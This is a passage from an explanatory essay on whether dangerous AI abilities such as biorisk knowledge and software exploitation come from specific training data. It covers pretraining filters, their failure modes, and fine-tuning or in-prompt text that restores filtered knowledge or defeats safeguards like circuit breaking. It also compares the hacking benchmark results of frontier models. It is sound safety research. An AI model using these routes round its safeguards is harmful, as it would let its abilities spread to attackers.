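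Even so, the model's knowledge in the city experiment clearly came from combining the researchers' statements with what it had learned in pretraining. A geographer who suspected a hidden location could have found Paris from the same distances. Similarly, an inspector who suspects a specific dangerous ability can look for documents that might contribute to it. A developer can then remove those documents, train another model and test whether the ability remains.

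## Removing the data to see whether the dangerous ability goes

If a dangerous ability comes from particular training data, a model trained without that data should lack it. Several teams have tested this by training otherwise similar models on filtered and unfiltered data. The comparison tests whether a different choice of data would have prevented the ability, but not whether the developer intended or foresaw it. Most of this research concerns biology, and it uses harmless questions and measurements as stand-ins for dangerous abilities.

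### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a two-step filter for pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance*. They began with scientific papers that experts had selected as a safe substitute for knowledge useful in biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and a second pass dropped the terms that had little to do with biological risk, leaving 6,178. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went on to a slower, closer review. About 92 per cent of the 410 million pretraining documents contained fewer and stayed in the data without that review.

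That second step used a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to separate hazardous biology from other text. The classifier scored each passage between 0 and 1, and the team removed the whole document if any passage scored above a threshold. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge on the web can take other forms, so the team also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The team then trained new models from scratch, replacing the removed text partly by repeating some of what remained, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

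In one test, the word list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but 56 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing. In the pretraining data, the word list flagged about 35 million documents, and the classifier scored fewer than 4 million of those above 0.5. The team preferred to remove too much, so when they used the classifier, they usually set the threshold at about 0.01, which kept a document only if it looked almost certainly harmless.

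A filter can also do well in testing and then fail in use. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways for Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was to train a model on hazardous text and flag any document it predicted much better than an ordinary model. The team had no labelled documents, so they had a model write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, classified these most accurately, scoring 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94.

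Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team tried the small model alone and a two-step filter that combined it with Sonnet. A model trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. They ended up using the small model alone, and the samples they read of what it had flagged contained the kind of information they wanted to remove.

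Developers can tell whether a filter has worked only by retraining the model, which takes far more computation than filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training, and each model took about 15,600 hours of processor time to train. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

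*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that tolerates some labelling mistakes. During training, the developer directs what the model learns from flagged documents into a reserved set of parameters, and later removes those parameters. Some of what the model learns from unflagged hazardous documents also ends up in those parameters, so it is removed too.

### What filtered models no longer know

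O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, and three other models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without being given the question. The team dropped those 405 questions. They also made a second version of the test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each answer separately instead of presenting the options side by side.

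| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice (%) | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version of the hazardous-biology test. When the researchers scored each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed only about half of that advantage, perhaps because a model can still use ordinary biology to rule out unlikely options. General skill hardly changed, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

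The filtered models might have done badly only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions, the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice exercises. Both improved by about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them remained.

Anthropic's filter had a weaker effect. It reduced the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing a third of its original advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues could have removed more data by lowering the threshold, but a filter that is too aggressive mainly damages the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

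Neither team filtered a model that was close to being able to help with a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it could answer half of the full WMDP-Bio test, and Anthropic's did barely better than guessing. Their results are good evidence that small models learn specialised facts from identifiable documents, but weaker evidence about the leading models. Filtering has already failed at least once in a larger model. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers tested a filter on gpt-oss, the company's open model, and found it ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others don't.

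### How long the gap lasts

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it on the material that was filtered out. This matters for safety and also helps show what filtering does to a model. If a few examples bring an ability back, the model probably had most of it already.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the text the filter was designed to remove. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models showed no increase in dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking apparently hides knowledge that is still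 in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step training run costs only about $50. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly hazardous material would take rarer expertise.

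The explanation for the slow recovery is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the gap in recovery speed between the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse without any change to their training data, so missing information may not be the only cause. This casts doubt on how durable the safeguard is, but not on the finding that the filtered models knew less to begin with.

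### Filtering single words, and what happens as models grow

A harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence. For example, a news story about a hospital's budget might include two lines on how doctors treat a rare infection. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those lines or remove the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the relevant tokens, either by replacing them with a blank marker or by leaving them in the text without training the model to predict them.

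Short fragments of text in the training data may be enough to give a model an ability. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in its English training documents. GPT-3 may have picked up its unexpected Italian in a similar way.

Rathi and Radford filtered training data to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in science or the humanities. In open-ended answers, a model trained with token filtering described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

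The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, it was about 1/7,000 as much with token filtering and about 1/30 as much with document filtering. These ratios make the loss of ability look larger than it is, because prediction error falls slowly as computation increases. If the error follows L = kC^(−α) with α at 0.05, as in the earlier example, 7,000 times less computation makes it 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 times as large, and 30 times less makes it about 1.19 times as large.

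The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as both grew. The unfiltered models kept getting better at medical text, while the filtered ones improved much more slowly. If large models acquired abilities regardless of their training data, the gap should have shrunk. At least up to 1.8 billion parameters, extra size did not make up for the missing text.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A much larger model may need only a few examples to learn something, so it could learn from the fragments that a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They compensated by filtering far more than necessary and training a larger model, which could still learn the wanted subjects from the remaining data. This approach sacrifices some general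 ability and requires more computation.

### Biological design models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to design proteins or to predict what a mutation will do. These models' abilities depend more clearly on their training data than a chatbot's do, because a model trained only on sequences cannot fill a gap in its data from a textbook, a lecture or a news story.

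Evo 2 is a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes all animals and plants) from its training data. As a result, it predicted the effects of mutations in these viruses very poorly. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared its rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements for viruses that infect humans. The correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

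The researchers then trained Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. After about 29 hours on a single processor, the correlation rose to 0.164, close to that of an older protein model trained without such a filter. How much the model improved on unseen viruses depended on how closely they were related to the ones it trained on. Training on some species quickly improved its predictions for an unseen species in the same genus. For an unseen genus in the same family, much longer training helped modestly in one case and had no significant effect in another.

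Wei and colleagues also tested whether the original Evo 2, trained on filtered data, had learned anything relevant. They fitted a simple formula to predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal activity, using 5,600 measured mutations as examples. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.159, almost as high as after retraining. They conclude that the model had learned something relevant despite the filter. But the same method reached about 0.10 with Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, so much of the result probably came from the 5,600 examples. All these correlations are low, and Wei and colleagues do not think malicious users could readily exploit Evo 2's present abilities.

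Nobody outside the developer can tell how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. To allow such a comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained matching protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed 4.8 per cent of the entries in the database.

Their comparison separates the effects of data and size unusually well. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without data filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. With filtering, increasing model size brought nearly all the usual improvement for proteins in the training data, but only about a third of it for viral proteins. The margin of error on that third is wide, from 13 to 60 per cent,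 and each model was trained only once.

The average also does not show the large differences between viruses. A single family, the one that unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for most of the loss. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference, possibly because the unfiltered models were not very good at predicting them to begin with.

Further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens and cost more to restore because filtering had left them further behind. The data missing from these models are mostly public, so they are not hard to find. The team therefore suggests that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

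### When the user supplies the information

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking fails quickly under further training, but it did stop models from using the abstract. The team therefore recommends combining it with filtering, though no combination survived an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

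Each prompt in the test included exactly the right passage, which made the task easier. Real users would have to find that passage first, and somebody who can find and understand a paper may not need the model. A more worrying case is an AI agent that searches for itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be a worse researcher even with access to the whole web. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

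The result also shows that filtering has a narrow effect. The filtered models lacked certain facts, but they could still read a technical passage and work out what followed from it. No one had tried to remove that skill, and removing it would also ruin the models for legitimate science.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Some of the difference comes from the number of relevant documents. A filter that catches 98 per cent of them would miss about one if 50 documents state a rare fact, but about 2,000 if 100,000 documents illustrate a general method. Those 2,000 may be plenty for a model to learn from.

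In practice the filter would not target most of those 100,000, because general explanations like those Ruis and colleagues traced contain no hazardous terms. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which identifies text by subject, can miss text that improves a model's performance in a subject without mentioning it.

This is also why medicine and virology suit these experiments. They have large specialised vocabularies and depend heavily on facts that few other documents mention. Other dangerous abilities may be harder to separate from useful ones. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such abilities, and give the example of offensive hacking, which is closely tied to cyber defence.

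Filtering works poorly on propensities too. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text sometimes resisted manipulation less well than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends on how much exact knowledge a behaviour requires. A model needs no rare facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, so it can learn both from almost any record of human conversation. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model cannot state it if those are removed.

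Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. They trained their models to decline medical questions while answering others. Models trained with blank markers in place of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did. Models that read those tokens but weren't trained to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than unfiltered models. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering can help models learn to refuse because they only have to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging what is harmful.

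### Abilities from data that passed the filter

Casper and colleagues leave open in their 2026 review whether unsafe abilities can emerge from benign data that passes a filter. The experiment in which GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances does not settle this, because it did not involve filtering a realistic dataset.

The protein models provide more realistic evidence. Maiwald and colleagues took a filtered model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap with the unfiltered model, which had not had this further training. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap.

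Permitted data therefore restored part of the missing ability, presumably because viral proteins follow some of the same rules as other proteins. But the unfiltered model improved too, and after the same training the filtered one was still 0.091 behind on viral proteins. Predicting viral sequences, as opposed to the effects of mutations, depended more narrowly on which data the models had seen. When the researchers excluded only some families of viruses, the models became worse at predicting those families, even though they still trained on the others, where their performance hardly changed.

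O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding synthetic documents full of false information about hazardous biology, but the models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like the subject, even when it was wrong, made the models better at guessing which answer looked right. If so, the models had gained a test-taking skill and no dangerous knowledge, but someone who looked only at the scores could not have told the difference.

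Casper and colleagues want researchers to find out how much harmless data it takes to produce a dangerous ability, how good the data must be, and whether either answer changes as models grow. They think the most useful experiments would make realistic changes to the training data of leading models. Only a few companies can afford such experiments. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are far smaller than the best current models, which are also much better at combining what they know.

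## Software hacking, where the two accounts meet the same models

The filtering experiments compare closely matched models, but those models are small and were tested on harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous abilities. For software hacking, testers have measured the dangerous skill itself in some of the world's most capable models, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI made public statements about whether they had trained for it. But neither company has published results for two leading models that differ only in whether they were trained on hacking tasks, so the evidence has to come from models that differ in several ways at once.

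An attacker must at least be able to find a vulnerability (a mistake in a program that somebody could abuse) and develop an exploit (a working way to abuse it). Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), warns against conflating these skills. The distinction matters for this dispute because general training seems to better explain how models learned to find vulnerabilities than how they learned to exploit them.

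### The April announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, its security researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test based on flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and made partial progress another 29 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

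Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at repairing flaws. They write that the skill "emerged", meaning both that it arrived quickly and that it was a by-product of other training.

It is less clear whether Anthropic predicted the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. However, the company describes the leap in hacking as something it saw in testing, so it apparently expected a strong model and learned afterwards how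 strong it was at hacking.

Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were previously unknown, including one that had been in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that the model cannot have memorised such flaws from its training data, which answers a common objection to claims of emergence. But the model could have learned the method from its data, just as the models that Ruis and colleagues studied learned to calculate slopes from documents that explained how.

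The statement about training could also be true even if some of the training tasks exercised hacking skills, because a company can use such tasks without setting out to produce those skills. Anthropic describes the training data only as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Readers can't tell from that description whether the model practised on thousands of hacking tasks or none.

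### How big the jump was

Part of the increase from 2 working exploits to 181 comes from all-or-nothing scoring, the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the share of attempts with at least partial success rose from 15.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 84 per cent for Mythos Preview. When partial success counts, the increase is still large, but it is about 5.5-fold rather than about 90-fold.

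Most of the working exploits also depended on the same two flaws. According to hugobowne, when Anthropic removed the two easiest to exploit, Mythos Preview completed an exploit in only 4.4 per cent of attempts. It still made at least partial progress in 85.2 per cent of them, compared with 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. The 181 successes are good evidence of a new skill, but they do not show that the model could exploit most of the flaws it received.

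Epoch AI measured the jump more broadly by combining about fifteen hacking tests, most of which test exploitation, into one index. It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

On these figures, someone extending the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. The ability was therefore foreseeable, but it came earlier than the trend implied, and a company that had planned its safeguards for the autumn would have been unprepared in April.

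Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview, saved before training had finished, was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Copies of one model saved at different times usually have the same number of parameters, so the improvement probably came from further training rather than a larger network. No public information shows whether that training included hacking tasks or only more programming.

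The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models could still improve, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding.

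Users' reports were mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance at exploiting flaws. It sees the model's main advantages at finding flaws as fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

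If earlier general-purpose models were already very good at finding flaws, that skill had been building up for some time. The abrupt improvement was in exploiting flaws, so a special cause such as targeted training would have the most to explain there.

### A model that its developer trained to find flaws

Two months before Mythos Preview, by contrast, OpenAI had said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its new programming model was "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, as a precaution.

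*Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex at software hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on short, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the attack scenarios with several stages. If targeted training produces sharp gains, GPT-5.3-Codex should have been much better than the models before it.

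OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives Irregular's scores for all three models:

| Type of task | GPT-5.3-Codex (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72 | 75 | 80 |
| Simulated attacks on networks | 86 | 68 | 100 |
| Avoiding detection | 53 | 52 | 53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to find software flaws, scored lowest of the three models in the category that includes finding them. However, Irregular ran it in OpenAI's software and the two older models in its own. Such differences can change scores considerably, so small gaps in either direction mean little.

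The results of OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. A pass required one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI considers this a clear improvement and attributes several of the new successes to better persistence and coordination over long tasks. The two models scored nearly the same, at 90 and 87 per cent, on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

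On its launch page, OpenAI reports that the new model solved 77.6 per cent of security competition puzzles, compared with 67.4 per cent for its predecessor, but in the system card it reports no material change on its set of professional-level puzzles. For the card, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which can hide an improvement in the success rate of single attempts.

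The clearest gains were therefore in carrying out long operations, which any training for long programming tasks might improve, and not in finding flaws, which OpenAI had trained for directly. This is only weak evidence against targeted training as an explanation for sharp gains, because OpenAI does not disclose how much targeted training it did, and a few hundred examples might have far less effect than a large collection of training environments. But it does show that a developer can train a model for a dangerous skill without producing a sharp gain in it. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) had linked the growing cybersecurity skill of OpenAI's models to their general improvement, and Irregular's results suggest that this improvement had already brought the older models about level with GPT-5.3-Codex.

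### Trying to leave the skill out

Soon after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic began releasing models whose hacking skill it had tried to limit. Together, these releases are the closest thing to an experiment on a leading model.

The first was Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but the quote doesn't include details of those efforts. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar at hacking, which is consistent with the efforts having worked.

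The test scores only partly support that reading. In one test, CyberGym, a model has to trigger each of 1,507 old flaws from a description. Anthropic reports 73.1 per cent for Opus 4.7 in its system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, while Epoch AI gives a revised score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6. The difference could be chance. On the Firefox test, however, the share of attempts with at least partial progress rose from 15.2 to 35.2 per cent. Anthropic has not published results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the efforts held the model back.

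Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on hacking tasks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, quotes this statement from the company's July 2026 launch announcement for Opus 5. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic adds that any hacking skill the model has "likely comes from general improvements in capability rather than targeted training".

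Anthropic ran the same two tests on these models and on its stronger Mythos line. The Firefox test starts every model with known crashes, so it measures how well a model exploits flaws. The other test, called OSS-Fuzz after a Google project, gives a model one of about 830 starting points in open-source software, with no hints about any particular flaw. The model has to find a flaw and then exploit it as far as it can. The figures below are from the system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September), and from the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic turned the safeguards off for these tests.

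| Model | Anthropic's account of its training | Firefox: at least partial progress (%) | Firefox: working exploit (%) | OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw (%) | OSS-Fuzz: top score (number of targets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce hacking skill | 35.2 | 1.2 | not given | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | Left out hacking tasks | 68.8 | 8.8 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | Left out hacking tasks | 87.2 | 52.4 | 79.4 | 4 |
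| Mythos Preview | Did not explicitly train the skill | 86.8 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 12 |
| Mythos 5 | General description of data | 90.0 | 88.4 | 80.0 | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | General description of data | not given | 98.0 | 78.7 | 17 |

Anthropic's model cards conflict on how often Opus 4.8 found flaws in the OSS-Fuzz targets. The Mythos 5 card reports that it did so in 61.5 per cent of them, but the Opus 4.8 card lists 61.5 per cent as the failure rate, and the Opus 5 card also reports a success rate of 38.5 per cent.

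The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence that hacking skill can arise as a by-product. Anthropic says it left hacking tasks out of both models' training, yet Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many targets and produced six times as many working Firefox exploits (131 in 250 attempts, compared with 22). Anthropic found the same pattern on ExploitBench, which divides the path from a known flaw to a complete exploit into 16 stages. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 stages and completed an exploit in 2 of 410 runs, while Opus 5 averaged 10.1 stages and completed an exploit in 99.

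Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous for general release, reached 9.9 stages on that test. On this measure of exploiting, Opus 5, a model trained without hacking tasks, caught up with it in under four months. Mythos Preview stayed ahead on the other two measures, completing more of the Firefox exploits and reaching the top score on 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

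Opus 5 was also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The gap was mostly in finishing exploits. On Firefox, the two models made at least partial progress about equally often, in 218 and 225 of 250 attempts. Opus 5 finished the exploit in 60 per cent of those attempts, compared with 98 per cent for Mythos 5.

Overall ability does not obviously explain this. Anthropic considers the two models comparable at AI research and development, and Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of the six automated research tasks scored in the card. If hacking depended only on general skill, two models this similar should also have been about equally good at exploiting vulnerabilities.

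### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated company or industrial networks. It judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small networks with weak security, once the attacker already has access. Anthropic reprints the findings in the Opus 5 card:

- On a simulated business network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. In its earlier tests the institute had recorded 6 of 10 for Mythos 5.
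- On a similar network with basic defences, no model finished. Opus 5 once got further than any other, to step 22 of 23, but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model.
- On a simulated industrial control system, only Mythos Preview had ever succeeded, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not, though on average it got further than Mythos 5.

With so few attempts, the difference between 8 and 6 successes could easily be chance. But these results fit the others if attacking the networks takes a different skill. The institute builds the networks around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker mostly has to notice familiar kinds of weaknesses, link them together and recover from mistakes, which depends more on persistence and planning than on developing a difficult new exploit. A model could learn much of that from long programming tasks.

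The results of another test of long attacks contradict this division. The test used nine scenarios from CyScenarioBench, the collection in which GPT-5.3-Codex had completed nothing. Anthropic reports success rates of 47.0 per cent for Mythos 5, 33.7 per cent for Opus 5, 24.4 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 3.3 per cent for Sonnet 5, which is from its cheaper line. Nine scenarios is a small sample, but the results suggest that Opus 5's disadvantage may extend beyond exploiting single flaws.

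The institute's networks are also easier than real ones because they are small, nobody is defending them, and the model starts with a foothold and an objective. They are useful for comparing models, but success on one does not mean the model could attack a well-defended company.

### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is too loose to establish either that models learn to find flaws from general training or that they learn to exploit them only through practice.

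Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found flaws in 76 to 80 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets, though Anthropic released them over five months and they differ greatly in their ability to exploit flaws. Their scores may be this close partly because the remaining targets are too hard for any current model to do much better. If so, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws without the test showing it.

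The two models probably also differ in size. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, but the launch announcement that Willison quotes lists Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and a lower price often means a smaller model. Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which also suggests that a model's place in the range matters.

A small general disadvantage could become a large one over a long task. If an exploit has ten equally difficult steps, overall success rates of 52.4 and 88.4 per cent correspond to getting each step right 93.7 and 98.8 per cent of the time. A difference of about five percentage points per step would be enough to produce the gap in success rates, and a larger model might have that advantage without any practice at hacking.

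That simple account does not fit the results at the halfway point. If each model's reliability were the same at every step, Opus 5 would complete the first five steps 72 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 94 per cent. In the Firefox test, the two were much closer: Opus 5 made at least partial progress 87 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 90 per cent. Either the last steps are harder, so that a small difference in ability shows up mainly there, or Mythos 5 had learned something specific about completing exploits.

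The public record does not show whether it had practised them. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data in almost the same general terms as for Mythos Preview, and adds that it used several methods of cleaning and filtering. It repeats this description for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said it had "intentionally avoided" hacking tasks in two Opus models, which might suggest that it does not avoid them in every model, since it would otherwise have little reason to announce the omission. But that is an inference from one phrase, and the company may have wanted only to reassure people about models it was about to sell widely.

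The evidence that Opus 5's training omitted hacking practice also comes from its developer, Anthropic. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of the training tasks, and Anthropic benefits from being able to say that a widely available model was trained without such practice. Willison hoped the omission would keep the US government from shutting the model down.

Even if the account is accurate, it is unclear what counts as "hacking tasks". Every large collection of web text includes discussions of security, so Opus 5 had presumably read about hacking even if it never practised it. Many bug-repair tasks also involve mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic lets all customers use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code because, it says, identifying bugs is "a core part of the secure software development lifecycle". If the people who selected training tasks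 also treated finding flaws as ordinary programming, they may have kept practice at it and removed only practice at exploiting flaws. That would produce the pattern in the results. Nothing confirms that they did this, but the possibility shows how much depends on which skills a developer counts as dangerous.

Outside testers have had the same difficulty with other skills. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release and interviewed an Anthropic researcher as part of that work. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on one AI research task. In comments published in Anthropic's system card, METR says it is "plausible" that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for similar tasks. The unusually large gain gave METR reason to suspect targeted training, but METR could not confirm it, even with access to the company.

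Anthropic could separate these explanations by post-training the same pretrained model twice, once with hacking tasks and once without, which would hold size and pretraining data constant. If both versions exploited flaws equally well, practice would not be the cause, and if only one did, general skill could not be the whole explanation. Post-training takes much less computation than pretraining, so the comparison should be feasible for a large developer. Anthropic would be deliberately building a more dangerous version, but it already restricts access to models such as Mythos Preview and could presumably restrict this one too.

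### Millidge's explanation and forecast

Millidge suspected that Mythos Preview was so good at hacking because Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train it on attacks. Anthropic's phrase "did not explicitly train" contradicts him if it means that the model never practised attacks. But both accounts could be true if Anthropic meant only that nobody set out to produce such a strong hacker.

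Millidge's main evidence was that the model had improved much more at hacking than at most other things. Opus 5 weakens that evidence. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the share of Firefox attempts that ended in a working exploit rose from 1.2 to 52.4 per cent. According to Anthropic, between the same two models the pass rate on a difficult compiler-writing task rose from 70.4 to 80.9 per cent, and the score on a robot-control task rose by about a quarter. These scales are not equivalent, but the improvement looks just as uneven as the one that made Millidge suspicious, even though Anthropic says it left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training.

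GPT-5.3-Codex also counts against a simple version of his explanation. He expected reinforcement learning on hacking to work quickly, but OpenAI trained this model directly to find vulnerabilities, and the gain in that skill was hard to detect. However, he was describing large-scale practice at carrying out attacks, and OpenAI says only that it trained the model to identify vulnerabilities.

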